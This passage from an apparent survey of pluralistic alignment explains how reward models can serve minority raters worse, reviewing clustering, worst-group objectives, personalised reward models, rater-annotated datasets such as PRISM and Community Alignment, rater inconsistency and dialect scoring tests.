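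Even accurate clusters need not match social groups. Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025), in *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, applied expectation-maximisation to 1,300 emotional-support conversations in which the people seeking help rated the replies. For their analysis, they placed a user in the majority if more than 60% of that user's ratings were above 3 out of 5. This put 81.4% of conversations in the majority and 18.6% in the minority, so "minority" here means less satisfied users, not a cultural minority. Both groups gave high ratings more often to emotional support than to practical help (94% against 91% in the majority, and 44% against 33% in the minority). The groups differed much more in how satisfied they were than in which kind of help they preferred.

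Fixing the number of clusters creates another risk. With two clusters and three groups, at least two groups have to share a reward model, and the larger group's preferences can outweigh the smaller's, as they did under pooled training. Developers who skip the separate reward model face the same choice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes extensions of direct preference optimisation that similarly infer hidden types of rater and train a policy for each type.

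### Training for the worst-off cluster

Several reward models still have to produce one policy, unless developers are willing to run a separate one for each cluster. Chakraborty and colleagues use a worst-group objective, a training goal that maximises the result of the group that fares worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

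Here $r_u$ is the reward model of cluster $u$. In each round, the developers compute the average score that each reward model gives to the policy's answers. They pick the cluster with the lowest average and update the policy to raise that average. The idea comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which judges a society by how its worst-off member fares.

Comparing clusters requires their scores to share a scale. Preference pairs don't supply one, so scores that fit the raters' choices equally well can lead to opposite policies. In the example, the majority's reward model puts A ahead by ln 9, or about 2.2, and the minority's puts B ahead by 2.2. Suppose both give B a score of 0. A then scores 2.2 for the majority and −2.2 for the minority, so the minority is worst off whenever the policy answers A, and the best policy always answers B. Now suppose both give A a score of 0.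 B then scores −2.2 for the majority, so the best policy always answers A. Both calculations leave out the KL penalty.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) found in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that reward functions learned for different users could have very different scales. They replace each raw score with the average probability that the user would prefer the answer to the alternatives. Answer A then scores 0.9 for the majority and 0.1 for the minority, and answer B scores the reverse. A worst-group objective on this scale gives each answer half the time, so both groups average 0.5. This is fair in that the averages are equal, but it treats a mild, consistent preference the same as a strong one.

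The objective doesn't depend on how many people are in a cluster. Three raters who click at random count as much as three thousand careful ones, and if their average score is the lowest, training will optimize for whatever pattern their reward model learned from the noise. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that deliberate manipulation is also possible. A minimum cluster size would exclude some of these cases, but it could also exclude a small group with a real grievance.

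*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024), which applies the idea to direct preference optimisation, offers a compromise. It minimises a mixture of the average loss and the worst group's loss:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g + \chi \max_g L_g$$

where $L_g$ is the loss on group $g$'s pairs, $\mu_g$ is the weight of the group in the average, and $\chi$ runs from 0 to 1. In the 80–20 example, pooled training has a loss of 0.41 for the majority and 1.24 for the minority, or 0.57 on average. Minimising only the worse loss brings both to 0.69, so the majority loses more than the average suggests. With $\chi = 0.25$, the minority counts as if it supplied 40% of the choices, and the predicted probability of A falls from 74% to 58%. From $\chi = 0.375$ upwards, the model is indifferent. Developers can choose how much average performance to give up, but no setting satisfies both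 groups when they want opposite answers.

### The experiments with GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2, a small early language model, which they trained to write film reviews. They simulated two groups of raters. The majority, with 80% of the data, preferred whichever text a sentiment classifier judged more positive, and the minority preferred the shorter text. When trained with a single reward model, GPT-2 wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. The worst-group objective led to reviews that were both positive and short.

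This conflict was easy to settle because the majority was largely indifferent to length and the minority to sentiment, so a short, cheerful review pleased both. The experiment shows that pooled training can miss a compromise that exists, but it doesn't test conflicts where no compromise exists.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 in the role of the raters. Each group consisted of 40 simulated users who followed one written instruction. The instructions came in three opposing pairs:

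- prefer answers that a primary-school pupil could understand, or answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand;
- prefer concise answers, or answers with all the background information;
- prefer friendly and funny answers, or unfriendly ones.

On the first pair of instructions, the researchers varied the ratio of the two groups and measured how well a single reward model predicted each group's choices:

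| Majority to minority | Majority's agreement rate | Minority's agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the minority's loss in accuracy came between 1:1 and 2:1. A developer who weighted the results by the number of raters could easily have missed it. With that weighting, overall accuracy is 69% at both 1:1 and 10:1, because the large majority outweighs the minority, whose accuracy falls from 70% to 42%.

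The 1:1 row also suggests that the groups weren't complete opposites. If both groups had judged the same pairs and always disagreed, their agreement rates would add up to 100%. They add up to 137%, so on a shared set of pairs the groups would have agreed at least 37% of the time.

Expectation-maximisation assigned every user to the right cluster after four rounds. Real people would be harder to sort, since these groups contained 30 training users apiece who all followed the same instruction. Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies and asked GPT-4 how often each policy's answers beat those of the original Tulu2-7B, judged by each group's instruction. In the table, the second group of each pair is the minority:

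| Reward for the policy | Simple | Expert | Concise | Detailed | Friendly | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group objective | 57.5% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| One reward model, 1:1 | 56.0% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| One reward model, 2:1 | 57.8% | 44.0% | 55.6% | 51.7% | 55.6% | 48.9% |
| One reward model, 6:1 | 54.8% | 48.0% | 52.1% | 49.4% | 58.1% | 46.7% |
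| One reward model, 10:1 | 55.1% | 45.1% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

With a 10:1 mix, all three minorities preferred the original model to the trained one more often than not. The worst-group objective kept every group's win rate above 54%, with little or no loss for the majorities. However, the clusters came from an even mix of users, so the fairest comparison is with the 1:1 row, where the advantage ranges from 0.8 to 8 percentage points. It favors the worst-group objective in all six groups, but it could be quite small, because the test had only 50 prompts and each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. GPT-4 also simulated the raters and acted as the judge, so the result depends on how GPT-4 represents such people's preferences.

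### Inferring a rater's preferences from a few answers

Clustering treats raters as belonging to a few distinct types. Poddar and colleagues avoid this assumption with variational preference learning, which represents each rater by a vector of numbers, $z$. An encoder network takes a handful of a rater's labelled pairs and outputs a bell-shaped distribution over possible vectors. The reward model then takes the prompt, the answer and a vector drawn from that distribution, and scores the answer for that rater.

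Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log p(\text{choice}\mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid \text{earlier choices})\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $q$ is the encoder's distribution and $p(z)$ is a standard distribution fixed in advance. The first term rewards correct predictions of the rater's choices. The second keeps the encoder from giving every rater an isolated, arbitrary location, so that a new person's vector is likely to fall somewhere the reward model can handle. A new rater needs no further training of the network. They answer a few questions, between two and eight in the main tests, and the encoder does the rest.

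Variational preference learning goes further than the distributional reward model of Siththaranjan and colleagues, which shows that raters differ but doesn't predict what a particular rater wants. Poddar and colleagues compared both methods with pooled training on UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores answers on several qualities. They created one simulated user who always chose the more helpful answer and another who always chose the more honest one, then removed the pairs of answers on which the users agreed. With a reward model built on Llama2-7B, accuracy was 47% for pooled training, 50% for the distributional model and 76% for variational preference learning. With GPT-2 and four types of user, variational preference learning had a smaller advantage over pooled training, at 61% compared with 53%.

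When two equally large groups always disagree, a model that gives each answer a single score should be right about 50% of the time, so the baseline had little chance of doing better. The method tolerated unreliable raters, still beating the baselines when the researchers flipped a quarter of a user's sample answers. When they flipped half, which left no information in the answers, it performed like pooled training. Poddar and colleagues named the lack of large datasets from diverse real users as the main limitation of their work.

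### Shared rewards with personal weights

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, tested a simpler design on real raters. They object to sorting people by demographics or personality because it overlooks differences within each category. LoRe, short for low-rank reward modeling, trains a small set of reward functions that all raters share, called bases, and gives each rater personal weights over them:

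$$r_i(x,y) = w_{i1}R_1(x,y) + \dots + w_{iB}R_B(x,y)$$

Here $R_1$ to $R_B$ are the bases, and rater $i$'s weights are non-negative and sum to 1. In the 90–10 example, one basis could score A 2.2 higher than B, and another could score B 2.2 higher than A. A member of the majority would then have weights of 1 and 0, a member of the minority would have 0 and 1, and someone torn between A and B would have 0.5 and 0.5.

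Developers learn the bases and weights together by minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss. They average the loss over each rater's choices before summing across raters, so a prolific rater counts no more than an occasional one. For a new person, they keep the bases fixed and fit only the weights, which requires very few of that person's choices. In the experiments, the bases were a single new layer on top of an existing reward model.

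Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PRISM, a public dataset that identifies its raters. They used 643 raters for training and another 643 as newcomers, with fewer than four training examples per person on average:

| Method | Accuracy for training raters | Accuracy for newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| Variational preference learning | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% |

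On real newcomers, variational preference learning did worse than no personalisation. PAL, which describes each rater as a mixture of prototypes, nearly matched LoRe on the training raters, with 70.8% accuracy, but reached only 59.0% on newcomers. LoRe's advantage was smaller for 40 paid workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. Trained on 150 examples from each of 20 workers, LoRe predicted the choices of the other 20 with 66.7% accuracy, compared with 64.3% for pooled training.

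These figures are averages over raters, so they don't show whether the agreement disparity between social groups shrank. The bases can also retain sampling skew. LoRe can only model a newcomer whose tastes resemble nobody's in the training set as a mixture of other people's tastes. Its weights cannot express a preference for B over A if none of the bases ranks B above A.

### Correcting for how people use a rating scale

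Some differences between raters concern the numbers they give more than the answers they like. When people rate answers from 0 to 100, one may give 80 to anything decent and another may reserve 80 for the best answer of the week. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this after training, without changing the reward model. For rater $j$, the method predicts a rating of

$$\alpha_j\, r(x,y) + \beta_j$$

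where the slope $\alpha_j$ describes how strongly the rater's numbers respond to the score and the offset $\beta_j$ is their baseline. (This $\beta_j$ has nothing to do with the KL penalty.)

A slope fitted to a few ratings is unreliable, so PEBS, short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, pulls it towards the population's average slope. The rater's own estimate gets the weight

$$\omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

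and the average gets the rest. Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of true slopes between raters and $V_j$ is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. Suppose the average slope is 1 and a rater's own estimate is 2. If $V_j$ equals $\tau^2$, the method uses 1.5. If the rater had supplied a third as many ratings, $V_j$ would be three times as large and the method would use 1.25. The offsets get the same treatment.

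On 1,394 PRISM raters, PEBS reduced the typical error in predicted ratings from 25.5 to 23.3 points (8.58%), compared with using one slope and offset for everyone. Most of this reduction came from the offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.46%. Pair accuracy stayed at exactly 68.34%, because a positive slope never changes the order of two answers and only one rater had a negative slope. PEBS therefore cannot reduce an agreement disparity. It could help where developers use the size of a score, for example when they combine scores from several people.

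Raj also checked whether raters' demographics explained their slopes and offsets. Of six characteristics, including age, region, education and politics, only gender had a statistically reliable link, and it accounted for less than 2% of the variation in offsets. Demographics evidently predict little about how people use the scale. They may better predict which answers people prefer, but this analysis didn't test that.

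The correction helped 71.9% of raters and hurt 28.1%. It pulls people with few ratings hardest towards the average, and Raj warns that these people may disproportionately come from under-represented populations. With about three ratings per person, the correction did worse than a single slope and offset shared by all raters, and it became worthwhile from five ratings. The raters developers know least about could end up with the least personalised correction, much as they did under pooled training.

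### From personal models to a shared answer

If each user can have their own policy or their own choice among answers, personal reward models may be enough. But a moderation rule or a public service has to give everyone the same answer, so somebody still has to decide how to combine the scores. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) combines them with an explicit vote. The method learns LoRe-style bases and weights, then selects a jury of personal reward models. A language model writes several candidate answers, each juror ranks them by its score, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman's experiments allow negative weights, which LoRe does not, so one juror can penalize what another rewards.

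To update the jury as values change, developers ask new people a small set of questions and fit only those people's weights. Freedman tested this on simulated raters from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with hand-written bases for six moral concerns such as care, equality and respect for authority. The personal reward models ranked between 86% and 91% of answer pairs the same way the raters did.

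The choice of voting rule mattered most when the jurors differed most. Freedman compared four rules on three questions, with juries of 30. The four rules usually picked the same answer in seven of the nine cases when all jurors came from one century, but in only one of three when the jury mixed all three centuries. On gender equality, the mixed jury most often chose the 16th-century jury's favourite under plurality voting, which counts only first choices, and under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices. Under the Borda count and the Copeland rule, it most often chose the 20th-century jury's favourite. The jury pool and the candidate answers were the same each time, so better personal models would not have removed the disagreement between the rules.

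Freedman also bounds how far a jury can drift from the current population if developers keep only the jurors from the last $\omega$ rounds of recruitment. The error is at most the sum of mistakes in the jurors' estimated weights, chance in who was recruited, and staleness. If values move by at most $\delta$ per round, staleness contributes at most $(\omega-1)\delta/2$. With five rounds and a drift of 0.1 per round, that is at most 0.2. A longer window reduces the effect of chance but keeps older opinions on the jury. The bound measures distance only within the fixed bases, so it leaves out any new value that bases learned from the original raters' preferences cannot express.

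## Preference data that records who the raters are

All the methods so far can learn only from the preferences in a dataset. To tell whether a reward model serves one group worse than another, researchers also need to know which group made each choice. Overall accuracy can hide a minority's low agreement rate, as it did in the Tulu2-7B experiments. Until 2024, public preference data rarely recorded who the raters were.

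In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) count 115 raters behind the 169,352 comparisons in HH-RLHF, but the dataset doesn't record which rater made which choice. OpenAI reported its raters' demographics for InstructGPT. Most human-written preference datasets since then have not included this information, according to Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*.

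### The people and conversations in PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links the ratings of 1,500 people to a detailed profile of each. The researchers recruited participants in November and December 2023 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. For the UK and the US, they used samples of at least 300 people each, matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. These samples still differed somewhat from recent census figures, and the researchers partly corrected the differences. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate national studies with quotas, so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate the sample. The participants were born in 75 countries.

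Each participant first filled in a survey about their background, described their values in their own words, and rated how much various qualities of a language model mattered to them. Most people wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers, with average importance scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were much more divided on whether a model should reflect their values (average 54, standard deviation 26).

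The participants then held six conversations with language models. Two could be about anything, two were about something important to the participant, and two were about something that people in their community or country would disagree on. The participant wrote the opening message, received up to four answers from a pool of 21 models, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show the number to the participant. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two answers at each turn. Kirk and colleagues collected 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers.

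Researchers can turn these ratings into preference pairs. Ratings of 80, 60, 35 and 10 give six pairs, and also show that the first answer beat the last by a wide margin. But people use sliders differently, which PEBS tries to correct.

Letting people choose their own topics also means that a group's ratings may differ only because its members ask about different things. Kirk and colleagues tested whether identity predicted topics and found that 11% of the regression coefficients were significant at the 1% level, where chance would produce about 1%. Older people, for example, asked more about elections and travel. But people who asked the same thing also rated answers differently. One cluster of conversations, all opening with some version of "Does God exist?", contained seven religious and seven non-religious participants.

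### How the choice of raters changes the winning model

When Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by how often each beat the others, the order depended on who was rating. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa. Some of this is probably chance, since the order of the top ten also changed considerably between random samples of 100 people.

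A second experiment simulated a developer who lets a panel of raters choose one model for everybody. The researchers repeatedly drew panels from the UK and US samples, selected the model that each panel's members rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited the rest of the population. Some panels were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people. Others had 100 members who were all male, all white, or all aged 45 or over.

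Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that the population rated worse. In the US, all-male panels served the population worse than mixed panels of the same size. All-white panels picked models that suited the population slightly better on average than representative panels did, so a developer who looked only at that average would have preferred them, but non-white people were worse off.

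The most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice when it appeared beside three others, so even a representative panel could not have found a model that most people preferred to the alternatives.

These experiments compared finished language models and involved no reward model, but researchers have since used PRISM to audit reward models. PRISM's limits also apply to those audits. Every participant spoke English, and the sample leans white, Western and educated. Crowdworkers may also rate differently from people who use a chatbot for their own purposes.

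The groups outside the UK and the US are small. Those two countries account for at least 600 of the 1,500 participants, which leaves an average of at most 27 people for each of the 33 national studies. According to Zhang and colleagues, the median participant made 19 comparisons, so a typical country has about 500 comparisons. Even if these were all independent, the difference between two countries' agreement rates would have a standard error of about 3 points. The true error is larger because choices made by the same person tend to be similar.

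### Gaps that arise before preference training

Better records of raters help only with gaps that come from the raters' choices. To find which training stages produce gaps, Ryan and colleagues compared open models before and after each stage. They used Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and models built on them, nine in all, including versions fine-tuned on example answers and versions that had also gone through preference training.

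For dialect, they used transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word and another guesses it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English, and the language model had to guess the word from the transcript. The original models managed only about 5% (Llama) or 8% (Mistral), with a gap of about 1 percentage point between dialects. After training, the gap reached as much as 17.1 points. Fine-tuning Mistral on example answers had these effects:

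| Fine-tuned model | American English | Nigerian English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 points | +20.3 points | +15.2 points |
| OpenChat | +36.3 points | +27.9 points | +20.3 points |

The training before the preference stage improved results for everyone, but most for Americans. Preference training changed much less, although in the Zephyr model it significantly improved results for American English alone. Most of the gap therefore existed before any preference data was used, so a more diverse set of raters could not have prevented it.

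The results by language were better. On a reading test in nine languages, accuracy rose in most languages and fell significantly in none. On a second test, where the model had to find the answer to a question in a passage, Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, while Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. The example answers the models were trained on probably explain the difference. Tülu's developers had meant to train it on English, but 13.1% of its examples were in other languages, compared with 0.1% of Zephyr's. All the chat models got worse at Bengali on this test, and Tülu's data contained only 71 Bengali examples.

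Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Before training, Llama 2 was 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, whereas Llama 2 Chat was 3.5 points closer to American opinion. Every training procedure they tested moved the models towards the US relative to Nigeria, Jordan and China, but not relative to Germany or Australia.

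Finally, they tested the Starling 7B reward model directly on 554 opinion questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, filling in the answer with each of 181 countries. Its average ranking of countries correlated at 0.93 with how favourably Americans viewed the same countries in a 2017 Gallup poll, and at 0.85 with the 2023 poll.

GPT-4 supplied the preferences behind Starling, so this bias can't simply be blamed on American raters. The bias hardly reached the language model trained with this reward model, which still ranked countries much as its base model did. Ryan and colleagues attribute this to preference training that rarely included such questions, so the reward had no chance to change the answers. A biased reward model therefore does harm only where the training prompts bring the bias out, and an audit of the reward model alone can overestimate the effect on users.

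### Why similar answers hide disagreement

Even a perfectly representative set of raters can't reveal a preference if the answers they compare don't differ on it. Zhang and colleagues use the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all four answers are secular, both groups may pick the best-written one. A reward model could then match both groups equally well, with an agreement disparity of zero, even though one group never saw the kind of answer it wanted.

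The linear scores that Chakraborty and colleagues use make the reason clear. The lead of answer A over answer B is

$$r(x,A) - r(x,B) = \phi \cdot \big(\psi(x,A) - \psi(x,B)\big)$$

If both answers contain the same amount of religious language, that feature cancels out when raters compare them, so adding more raters won't show how much weight it deserves.

To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, with nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They focused on two scales along which values differ around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security ("survival") to one on individual autonomy ("self-expression"). Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. The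 researchers had selected three of the answers to represent the two ends of one scale and a balanced position, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3 70B.

In every country, people's choices spread widely over both scales. Answers from 21 language models to the same prompts in English clustered at the secular, self-expression end, in a region that contained only 41% of people's scores. A set of four answers drawn independently from a model included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time.

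Zhang and colleagues address this by asking one model to write all four answers together and telling it that they should "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes a second answer of the same kind less likely. It raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60% and the share with a survival-oriented answer to 53%.

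They then tested whether models could learn a preference for each of the four values. On prompts from PRISM, GPT-4o acted as a rater who always chose the answer closer to one value. With PRISM's original answers, fine-tuned models expressed that value more strongly than the untrained model only about half the time, no better than chance. With the deliberately different answers, they did so about 70–90% of the time. Getting deliberately different answers from one model worked much better than drawing answers from 21 models. Because GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, the experiment shows which preferences models can learn from the data, but not how closely those preferences resemble those of real people.

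Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset with choices from human raters:

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Choices linked to raters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
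| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

A data-labelling platform hired these raters in the same five countries as the YouGov survey, but they are different people from its respondents. The full set is not nationally representative, though the researchers provide subsets with 2,215 raters balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. The prompts with ten or more raters may be the most useful for measuring gaps between groups, because researchers can compare how each group rated the same answers.

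Developers still have to decide which differences are worth showing people, and under the Borda count that decision can itself change which answer wins.

### Recruiting and reweighting raters

The simplest repairs for sampling skew are to recruit more people from a missing group or to give more weight to the ones already there. For reweighting, developers multiply the loss on each group's pairs by

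$$w_g = \frac{\text{group's share of users}}{\text{group's share of pairs}}$$

If a group makes up a third of users but supplied 5% of the pairs, weighting its pairs by about 6.7 and everyone else's by 0.7 makes the group count toward the average loss in proportion to its share of users.

Reweighting is cheap, but it adds no information. In a dataset of 1,000 pairs, the reward model would still learn the group's tastes from 50 pairs, and any odd choices among them would count nearly seven times as much as before. By the usual formula for weighted surveys, the 1,000 reweighted pairs would give estimates about as precise as 370 equally weighted ones. Recruiting raters costs more, but it reduces chance errors and can help a group that has no raters, which reweighting can't.

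For some topics, labelling may hurt the people whose judgement matters most. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, recommend that members of targeted communities help label hate speech about them, but warn that repeatedly reading slurs and threats causes psychological harm. They ask for fair pay, content warnings, mental-health support and voluntary participation. Neither recruiting nor reweighting can make one score right for two groups that want opposite answers, as in the earlier 90–10 example.

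### How raters and rating methods change the trained model

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how much the choice of raters matters compared with what developers do with the ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, which gave 27,375 ratings. An uncensored model had written the answers, so some were offensive. Everyone rated answers from the same pool, so differences in topic could not explain differences between groups, whereas in PRISM they might.

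Raters gave different scores to the same answer in about 85% of cases. According to the abstract, men rated answers "18% less toxic" than women did, but the regression behind this figure compares odds. If half of the women called an answer toxic, about 45% of the men would. The odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher among conservatives than among liberals, and 44% higher among Black participants than among white ones.

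Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven open models by direct preference optimisation, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared, and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' answers. Training on women's ratings made answers slightly less toxic than training on men's, by 0.035. Answers scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on white raters' than on Black raters'.

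Oddly, the groups who saw more emotional awareness in the answers produced models that scored lower on it. Perhaps their more generous ratings gave the models less contrast to learn from. GPT-4o-mini's scores may also be closer to how white liberals judge emotional awareness. No one asked conservative or Black participants which of the trained models they preferred, so the scores don't show that models trained on their ratings served them worse.

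The way the researchers processed the ratings had larger effects:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| All ratings, reduced to three points | −0.225 |
| All ratings, reduced to two points | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating for each answer | −0.158 |
| First rater's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

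Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.084 more than taking the majority rating, which is over twice the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's. Part of the advantage may come from having more data. Raters agreed fully on only about 15% of the answers, so the model in the last row had very little training data. But averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though, like majority voting, it leaves only one rating per answer. This is probably because an average preserves some information about the minority's view that a majority vote discards.

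The comparison of scales is weaker because Ali and colleagues collected only five-point ratings and converted them afterwards, leaving all neutral ratings out of the two-point version. People given a two-point scale might use it differently. Ali and colleagues also trained policies without a separate reward model and measured success by toxicity, so their experiments don't show which method would give groups more equal agreement rates.

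### When raters disagree with themselves

Keeping disagreement is worthwhile only if it reflects real preferences. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of it may not. They searched PRISM for cases where one person had rated nearly the same answer to nearly the same prompt more than once. In 136 of the 683 cases (19.9%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

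They examined 44 of the inconsistent cases, in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They judged that 25 involved content on which nobody would have a real opinion, such as a greeting, and that 14 involved opinions people seemed to form on the spot. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

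These figures don't show how often preference pairs would flip, since an answer that drops from 80 to 65 still beats one rated 30. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which ten people compared pairs of answers to their own past questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

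Such repeats put a ceiling on what any reward model can achieve. Suppose a rater picks their usual favourite with probability $p$ each time, independently. Two choices then match with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

This equals 0.68 when $p$ is 0.8. So a reward model that always predicted each rater's usual favourite would still match only 80% of their choices, or fewer if some preferences are firmer than others. This estimate is rough because it comes from only 75 comparisons, and it ignores people who called the answers equal the second time.

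If researchers repeated questions in every group, they could check whether raters' inconsistency explains a disparity in agreement with the reward model. Suppose one group repeats its choices 82% of the time and another 68% of the time. The highest agreement the model could expect is then 90% for the first group and 80% for the second, so a 10-point disparity could arise even if it had learned both groups' preferences perfectly. If both groups repeat their choices equally often, inconsistency is a much less likely explanation.

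In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 100 people, Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics and ideology explained almost none of the variation in raters' consistency. This is some evidence that groups are similarly consistent, which makes it harder to dismiss gaps between their ratings as noise, although small differences in consistency remain possible.

Removing inconsistent raters could itself introduce bias. In PluriHarms, removing them changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, because the more consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher. Ghafouri and colleagues read this as a sign that inconsistency isn't random error. But some of the difference may be a side effect of the scale, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

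People may also be more consistent on some questions than on others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two answers were, and their judgements stayed highly stable when they saw the same pair much later in reverse order. Preferences between answers may be less stable.

Repeated questions can't show whether raters interpret the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean supportive. Both would pass a consistency test, and their disagreement would look like a difference in preferences even though they were answering different questions. To detect this, researchers would need to ask raters how they understood the instructions.

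Explanations of a choice can help here. Muhumuza and colleagues studied HateXplain, a dataset in which three people labelled each social media post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that led them to their label. They looked at posts where raters split between hateful and offensive. In 58% of the pairs of raters who chose different labels, more than half of the words highlighted by either rater were highlighted by both. These raters had apparently read the post carefully but disagreed about where offensive becomes hateful. But with three raters per post and no demographic information, Muhumuza and colleagues couldn't tell whether the difference came from culture, personal interpretation or chance.

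### When several answers are acceptable

Forcing raters to pick one answer can also create disagreement where there was little. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge whether each of three answers to a prompt was acceptable, without choosing a best one. Three people judged each of 107 prompts. For instance, 1957 and 1963 can both be reasonable answers to when Malaysia became independent, because Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963.

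Participants accepted more than one answer in 70% of their judgements. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were approved by at least two people. Chua and colleagues conclude that picking one winner discards answers with majority support.

The 79% is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. When Chua and colleagues required all three people to accept both answers, the share fell to 21.5%, against about 18% by chance. The study shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but the counts give little evidence that they agree on which ones. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of such agreement. They accepted some of the discarded answers because these explained a local proverb well, or balanced moral principles against the risk to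 a person's job.

The difference between what raters prefer and what they accept matters most when a minority finds the majority's favourite unacceptable. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B but would accept either, while the other 40% accept only B. A forced choice gives A the higher score, and the policy will tend to write A. Acceptability judgements would show that everyone accepts B. Chua and colleagues note that a more diverse set of raters would not fix this by itself, because training would still turn their choices into a single winner. But acceptability judgements don't show which of two acceptable answers is better, so a reward model trained only on them would not learn to score an excellent answer above an adequate one.

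## How reward models score dialects and the writing of different groups

Few datasets contain enough choices from a small group to measure its agreement rate precisely. But researchers can test how a reward model scores a group's way of writing without recruiting raters from that group. They rewrite a text in another dialect without changing its meaning, or add a group marker to it, and compare the scores of the two versions. A reward model that responded only to content would score both versions equally.

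### What a paired-text test has to hold fixed

For an answer to prompt $x$ in two dialects, the gap is

$$\Delta = r(x, y_{\text{mainstream}}) - r(x, y_{\text{dialect}})$$

Researchers average this gap over many texts, then divide the average by a standard deviation because reward models use different scales. The result is an effect size called Cohen's $d$. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

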